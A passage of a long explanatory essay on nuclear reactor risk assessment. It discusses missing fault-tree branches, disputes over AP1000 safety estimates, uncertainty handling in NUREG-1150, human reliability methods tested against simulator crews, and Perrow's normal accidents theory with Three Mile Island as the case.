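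Its members disagreed about whether the Reactor Safety Study met that standard. Some were reassured that, in the three years since publication, nobody had found a new sequence that would double or triple the risk. They also noted that the highest core melt rate consistent with operating experience was less than a hundred times the study's estimate. If the study had missed a major kind of accident, they argued, some plants should already have come close to it, and apart from Browns Ferry, nobody had recognized such a case. They thought accidents the study had missed might multiply the risk by a small factor, but not by 10 or more. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up.

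The reassuring argument depends heavily on the word "recognized". If the true frequency had been ten times the study's estimate, or about 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year, the largest reactors would still most likely have completed their 300 reactor-years without a core melt. The members could rule out an error of that size only if engineers would recognize warning signs when they saw them.

The leaking pump seals support the critics' concern. When NUREG-1150 added them to the assessment of Surry, the calculated frequency of small cooling-water leaks rose tenfold. Such leaks had accounted for a third of the plant's estimated core melt frequency in 1975. The overall estimate of core melt frequency still fell by a factor of 2.6, partly because the plant had since connected the safety systems of its two reactors so that each could back up the other.

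Readers of a fault tree may not notice when branches are missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, tested this with a tree for a car that will not start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". Some people saw the full tree, and others saw one without three of the named branches. Both groups estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch. Anyone who noticed the gap should have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems".

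| Participants and branches removed | "All other problems", full tree | Share it should have had after removal | Share people gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General participants: starting, ignition, vandalism | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| General participants: battery, fuel, other engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Car mechanics: starting, ignition, vandalism | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

People mostly spread the missing share over the branches they could still see. The mechanics did better but still moved only about two-fifths of it to the right place, although they all knew about ignition systems. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a cause more weight when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one.

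The people in the experiment were reading a tree that someone else had drawn, while a PRA team spends years drawing its own, so the result is better evidence about reviewers than about analysts. But the Lewis Committee had called peer review the best way to make such a study credible, and a reviewer who doesn't notice a missing branch will be as confident as the analyst who left it out.

### One accident in 2.4 million years

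Later reactor designs came with much lower estimated accident probabilities than those of 1975, so small errors in the models matter more. Downer and Ramana (2020) argue in *Empires built on sand* that nobody could know such low estimates to be right. John Downer studies the sociology of technology at the University of Bristol, and M. V. Ramana works on nuclear policy at the University of British Columbia.

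The critics accept that engineers are usually right. Every test and model is a simplification, but bridges and cars generally work, and people soon find out when a model is badly wrong. Reactor assessments differ because they predict failures too rare for operating records to test the prediction. Engineers have to infer the failure rate from their understanding of the plant, including how its metal ages, how its operators behave and how the ground beneath it moves. An error in any of these can leave a possible accident out of the assessment. A small chance of such an error matters little if the claimed rate is one failure in 100 years, but a claim of one in a million years requires every important model to be almost certainly right.

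Downer and Ramana give the example of an expert who is 99.9999999 percent certain that a reactor will not fail, but only 80 percent certain that this number is correct. This is close to nonsense, since the number should already include that doubt. They add that engineers also need a correct understanding of the plant to design it safely, so a gap in their knowledge can make the reactor more dangerous as well as the estimate less reliable. They believe the accident record also counts against the estimates, but this argument does not depend on that record.

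Their case study is the AP1000, a reactor designed by Westinghouse. The NRC certified it in 2005 and a revised version in 2011. Westinghouse calculated that the core would melt once in 2.4 million reactor-years and that a large release of radioactivity would occur once in 27 million. It based these claims partly on a new emergency cooling system that needs no outside electricity. A steel containment vessel surrounds the reactor, and a concrete shield building with a water tank in its roof surrounds the vessel. In an emergency, valves open and water runs down over the hot steel. Air enters through openings in the side of the building, rises as it warms, and carries the heat out at the top. The tank holds enough water for about 72 hours.

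Arnold Gundersen, a former nuclear industry executive, argued that the openings let in moisture that could corrode the steel vessel, and that a building with holes in it could not hold back any radioactivity that leaked out. Westinghouse answered that inspectors would find corrosion long before it became dangerous, and the NRC agreed. Gundersen pointed to existing plants where inspectors had not caught it in time. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, corrosion had gone right through the containment's metal before anyone discovered it in 2009.

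The other objection came from John Ma, a structural engineer who had worked at the NRC since its creation. Westinghouse planned to make the shield building from factory-made sections of steel and concrete, using a weaker type for about 60 percent of the walls. In a test that pushed against the face of the wall, the weaker type proved more brittle than the American Concrete Institute's code allowed. The code also called for a test with the force running along the wall, but Westinghouse lacked the facilities for it and used computer simulations instead. Ma filed a formal dissent, arguing that nobody had shown that the building would survive an earthquake or a heavy impact.

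The NRC replied that the code's first test was not designed for this new type of wall, that earthquakes push mainly along walls and not against them, and that the simulations included conservative margins. It also said the code was not compulsory. Ma answered that an earthquake would push a round building in both directions at once, and that the software was meant for simpler structures. He also said engineers could not tell which values were conservative without understanding how the building behaved, which the missing test should have shown them. The NRC approved the design, saying it had no specific evidence that the simulations were wrong.

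Downer and Ramana conclude that the NRC settled both disputes by procedure because the evidence could not settle them. Their conclusion is persuasive, and it is hard to reconcile with the near-certainty required by an estimate of one accident in 2.4 million years. But the case does not show that the estimated frequency is too low, or by how much. Neither objector calculated how his concern would affect the core melt frequency, and Ma's dispute was about a building code, not a fault tree. Downer and Ramana concede that the AP1000 may be safer than other reactors.

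They also claim too much support from the Lewis Committee, which they quote as calling some of the regulator's key premises "conceptually impossible". The committee used those words only about mathematical completeness, and it recommended wider use of the method. Their argument is strongest against extreme totals. An engineer can still learn from a PRA that leaking seals account for most of Zion's core damage frequency, and have the seals replaced, without being almost certain of every model in the assessment.

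### The chance that the argument is wrong

The expert who is 80 percent certain of a tiny probability has left out a step, which is to combine the two judgments. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to do it. A calculated probability, they point out, is really the probability of an accident on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. The theory could be mistaken, the model could fit the problem badly, or someone could have made an error in the arithmetic. If X is the accident and A is the event that the argument is sound, then

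P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

An assessment gives only P(X | A), the chance of an accident if its argument is sound. The overall chance of an accident also depends on how likely the argument is to be sound and on the chance of an accident if it is not.

Suppose an assessment has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a serious flaw, and a reactor with a flawed assessment has a core melt once in 1,000 years. The table applies these invented figures to the Reactor Safety Study and the AP1000.

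| | Reactor Safety Study | AP1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated frequency per reactor-year | 0.00005 (1 in 20,000) | 0.00000042 (1 in 2.4 million) |
| Contribution if the argument is sound | 0.99 × 0.00005 = 0.0000495 | 0.99 × 0.00000042 = 0.00000042 |
| Contribution if the argument is flawed | 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 | 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 |
| Combined frequency | 0.0000595 (1 in 17,000) | 0.0000104 (1 in 96,000) |
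| Increase | 19 percent | 25-fold |

Allowing for the same doubt barely changes the older estimate but greatly raises the newer one. The AP1000 still comes out safer, but by a factor of about 6 instead of 120. Cutting its calculated risk to a tenth would hardly change the combined figure, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw.

Particle physics offers an extreme example of the problem. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. At an Oxford conference, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If even one physics argument in a billion contained a mistake, the chance of a mistake would be 10³¹ times that estimate.

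The formula's weakness is that it needs numbers for the case where the argument is flawed, and there is little to base them on. A critic could choose figures that make any technology look dangerous. Mistakes can also make an estimate too high, as an engineer might object, but when the estimate is tiny, these do not offset the mistakes that make it too low. If the AP1000's core could never melt, correcting the estimate would remove only one accident in 2.4 million years, whereas correcting a mistake in the other direction could add many times that. The formula cannot give a correct total, but it shows when an estimate is too small to take at face value.

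### What the practitioners did about it

NUREG-1150 was the NRC's most ambitious attempt to deal with uncertainty. Herbert Kouts, who had served on the Lewis Committee, chaired a review of its second draft, and Rasmussen was one of the reviewers. The NRC's James Taylor sent the review to the commissioners in August 1990, and its text is in his *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*. Most of the reviewers had spent their careers in reactor safety, and the group thought the study was a substantial step forward, so their criticisms deserve particular attention.

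Where the NUREG-1150 analysts lacked data, they formally questioned panels of experts. Specialists briefed each panel, and trainers taught its members to express their beliefs as probabilities. After several weeks of study, each expert gave answers in a private interview and wrote down the reasons. The analysts asked for a range of values with probabilities attached, rather than a single best guess, and averaged the experts' answers with equal weight. A computer drew one value for each uncertain quantity, calculated the risk, and repeated this many times with new values. The spread of the results gave the error band.

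This made visible judgments that earlier studies had often hidden, and produced much wider uncertainty bands. In some cases the average risk fell outside the range that held 95 percent of the results. This can happen when experts' estimates differ by powers of ten. If nine experts say one in a million and the tenth says one in 1,000, the average is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the estimate nine of them gave.

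Something similar happened with earthquakes, when five experts assigned weights to eight models of how ground shaking fades with distance. Four gave one model no weight, while the fifth, who had created it, gave it all of his. The model therefore received a fifth of the total weight, and according to the Kouts committee it was the main reason that this estimate of earthquake hazard was higher and more uncertain than a rival one from EPRI. The committee was also uneasy that the analysts had asked experts about the failure of pump seals, which engineers could have tested in a laboratory.

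Expert panels mainly address sparse data, but they also help when specialists disagree about which of several known models is right. They do little about omissions, because experts answer only the questions put to them. The NUREG-1150 analysts asked a panel how a concrete containment would fail if pressure built up over hours. The analysts later realized that pressure could also build up in seconds. They extended the experts' answers to that case themselves and did not take the results back to the panel.

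Analysts also began to separate random variation from lack of knowledge. Chance determines whether a particular valve opens the next time an operator needs it. Engineers also do not know whether valves of that type fail once in 100 attempts or once in 30, though more records would help them find out. The Kouts committee said the uncertainty bands in a PRA should mainly describe this lack of knowledge.

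The distinction can change the result as well as its description. Suppose engineers think a type of pump fails either 1 time or 19 times in 10,000, and consider the two rates equally likely. The average rate is 1 in 1,000, and squaring it gives a one-in-a-million chance that two pumps both fail. But two pumps of the same type will both have the low rate or both have the high one. Squaring each rate before averaging gives 1.8 in a million. The distinction therefore helps with sparse data and corrects for one kind of dependence, but it does not reveal a shared cable or air tank.

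To estimate dependent failures, NUREG-1150 used a modified beta factor for pumps, valves, batteries and diesel generators. The Kouts committee considered the method up to date in most respects but found the analysis hard to follow. NUREG-1150 had not applied the method to the electrical circuits that control the equipment. The committee also wanted better evidence for the chance that all of a plant's batteries would fail together, since the final results depended heavily on it.

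The NRC's main guidance on uncertainty, first issued in 2009 as NUREG-1855, covers all three problems to some degree. It tells analysts to carry the uncertainty in failure rates through the whole calculation. Where experts disagree about a model, including one of dependence, analysts should repeat the calculation with another reasonable assumption and see whether the decision changes. Where an assessment leaves out a known hazard, they should estimate an upper limit for it or avoid decisions that depend on it. This would suit some of the gaps that the Kouts committee listed in NUREG-1150, such as accidents that begin while a reactor is shut down, but it cannot be done for hazards that nobody has thought of.

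For those hazards, practitioners rely on safety margins and extra barriers. Engineers make a structure stronger than their calculations require, and they put a containment around the reactor even if they think a core melt very unlikely. A strong containment can hold back radioactivity whether or not anyone foresaw the accident that released it. For this reason, the Kouts committee gave more credit to a low release risk that came from a moderately low core damage frequency and a reliable containment than to one that came mainly from an extremely low core damage frequency. The AP1000 figures are of the less credible kind, because the containment and everything else after a core melt reduce the chance of a large release by a factor of only 11. The rest of the low risk estimate depends on the claim that the core will almost never melt.

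Barriers can also fail together. NUREG-1150 calculated that the containment at Surry would hold in 81 percent of core damage accidents. Radioactivity would bypass it in 12 percent, for example through a pipe leading outside, and the containment would fail early in only 1 percent. Most of the danger to the public therefore came from accidents in which a strong containment building would not help.

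Some European countries dealt with uncertainty about the containment by installing vents that let gas out through a filter before the pressure can burst the building. Opening a vent unnecessarily might release a little radioactivity, but the Kouts committee thought this reasonable because the vents removed much of the doubt about a far larger release. A vent relieves any slow rise in pressure, whatever the cause, so it protects against some accidents that are missing from the trees. But engineers still have to know roughly what pressure the building can stand, and Ma complained that for the AP1000 they were relying on a margin they had not tested.

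## Can human error be given a probability?

Critics of PRA argue that a failure rate cannot describe how reactor operators behave, because what people do depends on what they think is happening. A valve can fail in only a few ways, and engineers can test many identical ones. An operator, by contrast, can misread a gauge, skip a step to save time, or act promptly on a mistaken idea of what has gone wrong. Operators can also save a reactor by using equipment in a way no designer planned.

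A risk assessment has to include human actions, because the estimated risk will be too low if it ignores people's mistakes and too high if it ignores their actions that prevent accidents. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, reported that many analysts thought human error might account for as much as 50 percent of system failures at full power, and as much as 70 percent at low power or during shutdown.

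### The Browns Ferry fire

On March 22, 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant used a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall, and set fire to the foam sealing the gap. Lewis and colleagues called the fire the most serious accident yet at an American commercial reactor cooled by ordinary water. It disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. When the last relief valves failed, the operators could no longer keep the pressure in the reactor low. The only pump still adding water belonged to the system that moves the control rods, and it was too small to keep the reactor supplied for long. The staff repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

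They also made mistakes, such as not using water on the fire early on. But the committee concluded that human intervention had saved the reactor, although human error had started the fire. In the Reactor Safety Study, Rasmussen's team did not treat fire as an important cause of accidents and, outside a separate analysis of Browns Ferry, gave trained staff no credit for improvising.

In that separate analysis, the team put the chance that such a fire would lead to a core melt at 1 in 300. The committee declined to say whether this was right, because it could find few events in the fire that had happened by chance. It pointed out that hundreds of cars pass within five feet of a driver on a two-way street every day, but these are not near misses, because the other drivers are steering. It objected in the same way to treating repair times as random without modeling how the repairs were done.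 How soon a crew fixes a valve depends on what broke and what they know about it.

The committee called the failure to credit human adaptability a major source of pessimism in the study, though it admitted that it had no numbers to support its view of how much operators help. But it was "unconvinced" that accidents started by people added only a negligible amount to the risk, and it suspected that Rasmussen's team had overlooked some sequences in which a human error had important consequences.

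None of the committee's members specialized in human behavior. The specialists they consulted thought the team had estimated error rates well, considering how weak the data were, but nobody had reviewed the estimates in depth, and reviewers of the study had said surprisingly little about human error. Event trees were also an awkward way to represent human actions. An operator may have only a few minutes in which an action will work, and a branch that allows only success or failure has no natural way to include that time limit.

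### From a base rate to a checked task

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of a PRA that gives probabilities to such errors. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out the most widely used early method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983). The analyst divides a task into small steps, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch, and draws an event tree of them. Each step gets a base error probability, which the analyst then adjusts for conditions such as stress, training, and the quality of the controls and written instructions. If the base probability is 1 in 500 and the analyst judges that stress makes the error five times as likely, the adjusted probability is 1 in 100. (These numbers are invented.)

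The next step is to allow for dependence, since a person who has made one error may be more likely to make another, and a colleague may repeat it. Swain and Guttmann defined five levels of dependence, each with its own equation. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are cases of one formula. If k is the chance that the second person fails when working independently, and a is the degree of dependence from 0 to 1, then

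P(second fails | first failed) = a + (1 − a) × k

Suppose one operator sets a valve and another checks it, and each makes an error 1 time in 100.

| Dependence | Chance that the checker fails if the first operator has | Chance that both fail | Both fail once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (a = 0) | k = 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10,000 tasks |
| Low (a = 1/20) | (1 + 19k)/20 = 0.0595 | 0.000595 | 1,700 tasks |
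| Moderate (a = 1/7) | (1 + 6k)/7 = 0.151 | 0.00151 | 660 tasks |
| High (a = 1/2) | (1 + k)/2 = 0.505 | 0.00505 | 200 tasks |
| Complete (a = 1) | 1 | 0.01 | 100 tasks |

The checker cuts the error rate to a hundredth if the two people's errors are independent, but only to about half under high dependence, a 50-fold difference. Under high dependence, a more careful checker would hardly help. If the checker's own error rate fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, both people would still fail about once in 200 tasks, because nearly all the joint failures come from whatever they share. The beta factor has the same effect on identical pumps.

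The effect of this disagreement on a whole assessment depends on what else can go wrong. In the invented injection system described earlier, a maintenance worker leaves the line closed 3 times in 1,000, and the whole system fails 1 time in 100. Adding a checker with a 1 percent error rate would lower the system's failure probability to 0.0070 under independence and 0.0085 under high dependence. The disagreement shrinks from a factor of 50 to about 20 percent because pumps and valves cause most of the failures. It would not shrink this way in an accident sequence that consists mainly of human errors.

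Swain and Guttmann documented no basis for the values 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2, and in their handbook they recommended revising them when data became available. According to Yang and Park, analysts have kept using them unchanged for more than forty years.

Psychology offers some guidance on which level to choose. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, a simpler method that borrows THERP's approach to dependence, Whaley and Kelly (2012) trace dependence between large tasks to a shared mindset. A crew that has misjudged an accident will keep making errors that follow from the misjudgment until an alarm, a colleague or some other source of new information corrects it. An operator who understands the situation but presses the wrong button is no more likely to make the next error. The analyst therefore needs to know why the first error happened, but Whaley and Kelly concede that analysts are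 unlikely to have this information in an ordinary plant assessment. They also warn that a change of crew does not guarantee independence, since a whole organization can share a mindset.

### Predictions against real crews

The European Commission's research center at Ispra, Italy, organized an early test of such methods in the 1980s. Fifteen teams from eleven countries analyzed the same two cases, one involving routine testing and maintenance and the other a disturbance that operators had to diagnose and correct. Their estimates differed widely, even between teams that used the same method. Because the exercise compared the teams' estimates only with one another, it could not show which were right.

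A later experiment compared analysts' predictions with what operators did. The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) reports how 14 crews of licensed operators handled simulated accidents at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research program in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts from industry, regulators and research institutes submitted 14 sets of predictions, using THERP, its descendants and several newer methods. The Halden staff analyzed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions, and the assessors reviewed the predictions before learning how the crews had done.

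The simulated plant was a pressurized water reactor, in which hot water from the reactor passes through steam generators and boils a separate supply of water. In one pair of scenarios, a tube inside a steam generator burst, and the crew had to work out which generator was leaking and close it off. All 14 crews succeeded in the easy version. In the harder version, radiation instruments that help identify the leak also failed, and 7 of the 14 did not complete the task.

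In the other pair, the steam generators lost their water supply. A crew that cannot restore the supply must "bleed and feed", releasing hot water and steam from the reactor's cooling system while pumping cold water in. The procedure called for this once the level in two of the three generators fell below 12 percent. In the harder version, two of the three level gauges stuck at false readings, so the instruments could never show two generators below that level. Simulator problems limited the usable results to ten crews, and only three of them started to bleed and feed before the generators ran dry.

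Two of those three crews succeeded by accident, because their mistakes had raised the pressure in the reactor, which was a separate signal to start. One had misunderstood a step in the procedure, and the other had called a meeting and never ended it. Only one crew noticed that the gauges were wrong, but the assessors marked it down for waiting too long afterward. Most of the others were too absorbed in trying to restore the water supply to question the levels.

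The teams' predictions varied widely, although every team had received the same detailed description of each task. After the NRC set aside the single highest and lowest estimates for each task, the rest still spread over a factor of about 100 in the tube scenarios and a little more than 10 in the loss-of-water scenarios. By comparison, the Reactor Safety Study had claimed to know the probability of a whole accident to within a factor of 5.

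As a group, the analysts correctly predicted which loss-of-water scenario would be harder, and on average they put the four most difficult tasks in the tube scenarios in the correct order. But individual teams often ranked the tasks wrongly, and some gave almost the same probability to tasks of very different difficulty.

The most serious error was optimism about the hardest tasks. Some analysts assumed that once a crew had chosen the right emergency procedure, it would more or less follow the steps, but crews have to keep interpreting the plant's behavior as they read. Others described the difficulties that the crews later had, but did not raise their error probabilities to match. No method's estimates were consistently too high or too low, which undermines the common regulatory practice of treating a simple method's estimate as a safe upper limit.

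The experiment could not test small probabilities. If crews failed a task 1 time in 10, all 14 would still succeed 23 percent of the time, so a perfect score hardly distinguishes that rate from the 1 in 1,000 that an analyst might claim. The designers also made the harder scenarios difficult on purpose, so a 50 percent failure rate does not describe ordinary accidents. The crews were short one operator and used computer screens instead of their home plant's control panels, though the observers thought only the missing operator made the loss-of-water task harder.

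The experiment also did not show whether the spread came from the methods or from the people using them. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, by Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), describes a follow-up at an American plant's training simulator. It was meant to separate the two causes by having several teams apply the same method. Part of the variation came from the analysts, as it had at Ispra.

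### Does one failure lead to another?

The Halden results also test THERP's dependence equations. The seven crews that let the steam generators run dry had a second chance to bleed and feed before the core was damaged, and all seven took it. Under high dependence, each crew would have had at least an even chance of failing again, so the probability of seven successes would have been less than 1 percent. Moderate dependence fits better, because it would allow seven successes about a third of the time.

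Most of the analysts had used THERP's equations here and been too pessimistic. The NRC blamed the habit of choosing a level of dependence based on fixed facts, such as whether the same crew was using the same procedure in the same place. By the second chance, the plant's condition had changed and the crews had new information. Whaley and Kelly would expect that to break a mistaken mindset.

Yang and Park got much higher figures from a different experiment. They used records of student operators raising a simulated reactor's power from 2 to 50 percent to estimate the degree of dependence for eight pairs of actions. The estimates ranged from 20 to 100 percent, all far above the 5 percent that THERP calls low dependence.

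These estimates are preliminary, and each comes from only one or two trials in which a student failed at both actions. They are also probably too high. Yang and Park assumed that a student unaffected by earlier errors would fail 1 time in 1,000, a standard value from SPAR-H. But the students failed some actions as often as one time in three, and if that was simply because an action was hard, the formula counts the extra failures as dependence. For one pair of actions, using the students' own failure rate instead cuts the estimate from 53 percent to about 30 percent. Yang and Park avoided the observed rates because earlier errors might already have raised them, so the true figure for that pair may lie in between.

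The two experiments do not necessarily conflict. Swain and Guttmann designed the equations for small steps such as pressing buttons. Whaley and Kelly say dependence is the rule between such steps, but they think it is the exception between larger tasks, such as the two chances to bleed and feed. Later analysts have often applied the same equations to these larger tasks.

### Errors of commission

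A fault tree lists what the plant needs, so an analyst working from one asks whether the crew might fail to take a needed action. Operators can also take a wrong action that makes an accident worse, which analysts call an error of commission. At Three Mile Island in 1979, for example, operators cut back the emergency cooling water because they misread the state of the reactor. Most plant assessments left such errors out. A person could do an unlimited number of wrong things, so the problem of completeness is worse here than for equipment.

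In the 1990s the NRC sponsored research on these errors, including its *Multidisciplinary Framework for Human Reliability Analysis*. This work led to ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis). Analysts using it start with a harmful action rather than a base error rate, and search for circumstances in which a competent crew would think the action was correct, such as a false gauge reading combined with a procedure that does not fit the accident. They then estimate how often those circumstances would arise and how likely the action would be if they did, and multiply the two.

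The Halden results give some support to this approach. The same 14 crews had no failures at the task when the radiation instruments worked and seven when they didn't. If those instruments failed in 1 tube rupture out of 100, crews would fail in 1 rupture out of 200 from this cause alone, however reliable they were the rest of the time. An analyst who started from the failure rate with working instruments and multiplied it by a factor for stress could easily miss this.

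The NRC found that ATHEANA and similar methods produced richer accounts of how crews might fail, and that these often matched what the crews did. The probabilities were not reliably better. Experts had to use judgment to assign a probability to each account, and another group might have assigned a different one. The experiment also scored crews mainly on whether they completed necessary actions, so it is weak evidence about errors of commission.

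The NRC and EPRI responded by developing a hybrid method, the Integrated Decision-tree Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS). It gives analysts a list of ways a crew can fail, such as missing an alarm or misinterpreting a procedure, with a decision tree for each. The analyst answers questions about the conditions, and the answers lead to a probability that experts set in advance. This should make analysts more consistent, which was the main aim, but they can still all be wrong if the experts chose a poor probability or the list lacks the relevant kind of failure.

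### Do assessments assume better workers than plants have?

In the UCS report *Failing the Grade*, the group's nuclear safety engineer, David Lochbaum (2000), argued that risk assessments assume workers make fewer mistakes in accidents than experience justifies. He relied partly on an analysis by the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory of 20 recent events at nuclear plants. Human performance contributed more than 90 percent of the risk in those events on average, compared with 5 to 8 percent in the assessments.

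These percentages measure different things. An assessment covers every accident the analysts can think of, including those caused by earthquakes and long power failures that may not happen during decades of operation. The laboratory calculated how much human performance contributed to the importance of events that had already occurred. People could cause most of the trouble at plants in a typical year and still account for a modest share of the total risk, if most of that risk comes from rare equipment failures or natural disasters. The gap therefore does not show that assessments underestimate human error by a factor of more than ten.

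The laboratory's other, more damaging finding is that most of the important human factors in the 20 events were missing from the assessments. Many involved latent errors, such as leaving a valve shut after a test, which go unnoticed until something else goes wrong. This supports the broader complaint that assessments leave out human causes. It provides less evidence about how workers behave during an accident, since they make latent errors beforehand.

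Lochbaum also described an assessment of the used-fuel pool at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. The analysts assumed that workers would start restoring cooling as soon as the water reached 125 degrees Fahrenheit. Lochbaum and another engineer pointed out that the workers had no instruments to read the temperature. The NRC kept the assumption, arguing that the plant's license required the pool to stay below 125 degrees and that workers were trained to obey the license. Lochbaum estimated that the assumption lowered the calculated probability of an accident by a factor of at least 10 and perhaps 100. He was a party to the dispute, but his account shows a real danger in giving operators more credit, as the Lewis Committee wanted. An analyst who adds a rescue by workers to the tree has to check that they could know it was needed.

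The best evidence for Lochbaum's claim about accidents came later, from Halden, where analysts were too optimistic about the hardest tasks. But this evidence supports his claim only in part, because the same analysts were too pessimistic about crews that got a second chance, and no method was consistently too optimistic. Assessments are most likely to overestimate how well workers will perform when instruments mislead them, and to underestimate it when workers have time and new information.

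## Can the organization that runs the plant be put into the model?

Human reliability analysts estimate the probability of individual mistakes, but they seldom consider whether the plant has cut its maintenance staff or whether managers reward quick repairs, although either could affect every worker and every machine they look after. Sociologists objected that PRAs therefore leave out a cause that many different failures share. Charles Perrow of Yale University, the best known of them, went further and argued that some kinds of plant will eventually have a serious accident, however carefully people run them, and that analysts cannot foresee it by listing component failures.

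### Perrow's theory

Perrow had no background in industrial accidents when a government commission asked him to help investigate the one at Three Mile Island in 1979, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*. He turned what he learned into a general theory in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, he sorts systems by two properties.

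The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. One part may serve several systems, unrelated equipment may sit close together, and operators may have only indirect readings of what is happening. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex. An assembly line is "linear", because a breakdown in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

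The other property is tight coupling, which means that the process cannot wait, the steps must follow a fixed order, and there is little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can take over an absent teacher's class.

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly coupled | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
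| Loosely coupled | Assembly lines, trade schools | Universities |

Perrow started from the fact that equipment, procedures and operators all fail at times, which is why engineers add alarms and backups. In a complex system, two or more small failures will occasionally combine in a way nobody anticipated, get past the safeguards and baffle the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, the damage spreads before the operators can work out what is wrong. Perrow called this a system accident. He considered it "normal" because it arises from the way the system is built, though it may be very rare. He contrasted it with the much more common component failure accident, which better design, maintenance or management could have prevented.

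Perrow's argument directly challenges the fault tree. A plant with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 possible pairs of failures and 41 billion possible groups of four, too many to examine one by one. Practitioners can answer that a computer can search a fault tree for every combination of failures that would stop the cooling. But the computer can follow only the connections the analyst has drawn. The interactions that worried Perrow run through connections missing from the diagram, or through an operator's mistaken understanding of the plant.

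Perrow also doubted that adding safety devices would solve the problem. He cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argued that backups and safety devices may do more harm than good. Each new device adds connections, can itself fail, and gives operators another signal to interpret. Suppose a new valve cuts one kind of accident from 10 to 2 in 100,000 reactor-years, but sometimes sticks open and causes 9 accidents of another kind over the same period. The total rises from 10 to 11, but an analyst who has not thought of the valve sticking will report that the risk has fallen by four-fifths.

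Perrow thought better management could not fully solve the problem either, because the two properties call for opposite kinds of organization. The operators closest to the equipment need the freedom to act on what they see when failures interact unexpectedly, but someone at the top has to coordinate an immediate response when failures spread quickly. He thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, for an organization to do both. He concluded that society should abandon some technologies with the potential for catastrophe, scale them back, or redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

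### Three Mile Island

Perrow's main case began early on March 28, 1979, in the second reactor at Three Mile Island, a pressurized water plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but their water could not get through because workers had left valves in the line closed after maintenance. Nothing was carrying heat away from the reactor's cooling water, so its temperature and pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let steam out, and the reactor shut down automatically.

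The relief valve should have closed again when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it. A light in the control room seemed to indicate that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the closing signal had been sent. Emergency pumps then began forcing water into the reactor, as designed.

The operators had no direct reading of how much water covered the core, so they relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure and has the relief valve at its top. That level was rising because steam forming in the reactor pushed water up into the tank. The operators had been trained not to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps. The water around the top of the core boiled away, and the core began to melt. About two hours into the accident, a newly arrived worker suspected the relief valve and had another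 valve in the same line closed. By then the damage was severe, and about half of the core eventually melted.

Perrow counts four initial failures: the loss of the main water supply, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. The first three had all happened before, and the light was a recently installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of the four alone. Perrow's summary is that "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted by the philosopher Daniel Little in *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

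Practitioners can argue that risk assessment had identified the right dangers before the accident at Three Mile Island, but the NRC had kept concentrating on others. In September 1978, six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues noted that the Reactor Safety Study had identified three important contributors to risk: small losses of cooling water, human errors, and transients, which are disturbances such as a loss of the steam generators' water supply. They complained that neither the NRC's researchers nor its regulators had adjusted their priorities to match. The accident began as a transient, became a small loss of cooling water when the valve stuck, and turned into a core melt after an operator error.

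This reading is right that the NRC should have studied small leaks more closely. Its researchers might well have discovered that a leak at the top of the pressurizer can make the water level rise, and the operators' training could have included it. But the study's analysts had not foreseen that a crew would deliberately turn down working pumps, the error of commission that turned a manageable leak into a meltdown. Three Mile Island is therefore better evidence for using PRA to decide what to investigate than for the core melt frequency the study calculated.

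The accident also does not fit Perrow's theory perfectly. He writes that in the purest kind of system accident nobody does anything seriously wrong, but he also says people at all levels of the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. The NRC's own investigation, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, blamed management for the state of the whole industry. In Rogovin's words, the main deficiencies in reactor safety "are not hardware problems, they are management problems".

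### Does the theory hold up?

Perrow lists eight traits of complex systems and six of tightly coupled ones, but gives no scale for measuring them and no rule for combining them. He placed each industry on his chart by judgment. Someone who knows that a plant has had a baffling accident can easily call the plant complex, and the theory then explains nothing. Coupling is also hard to judge in advance. Before the year 2000, many people feared that the way computers stored dates would cause failures that spread around the world. Many computers failed, but the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow conceded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

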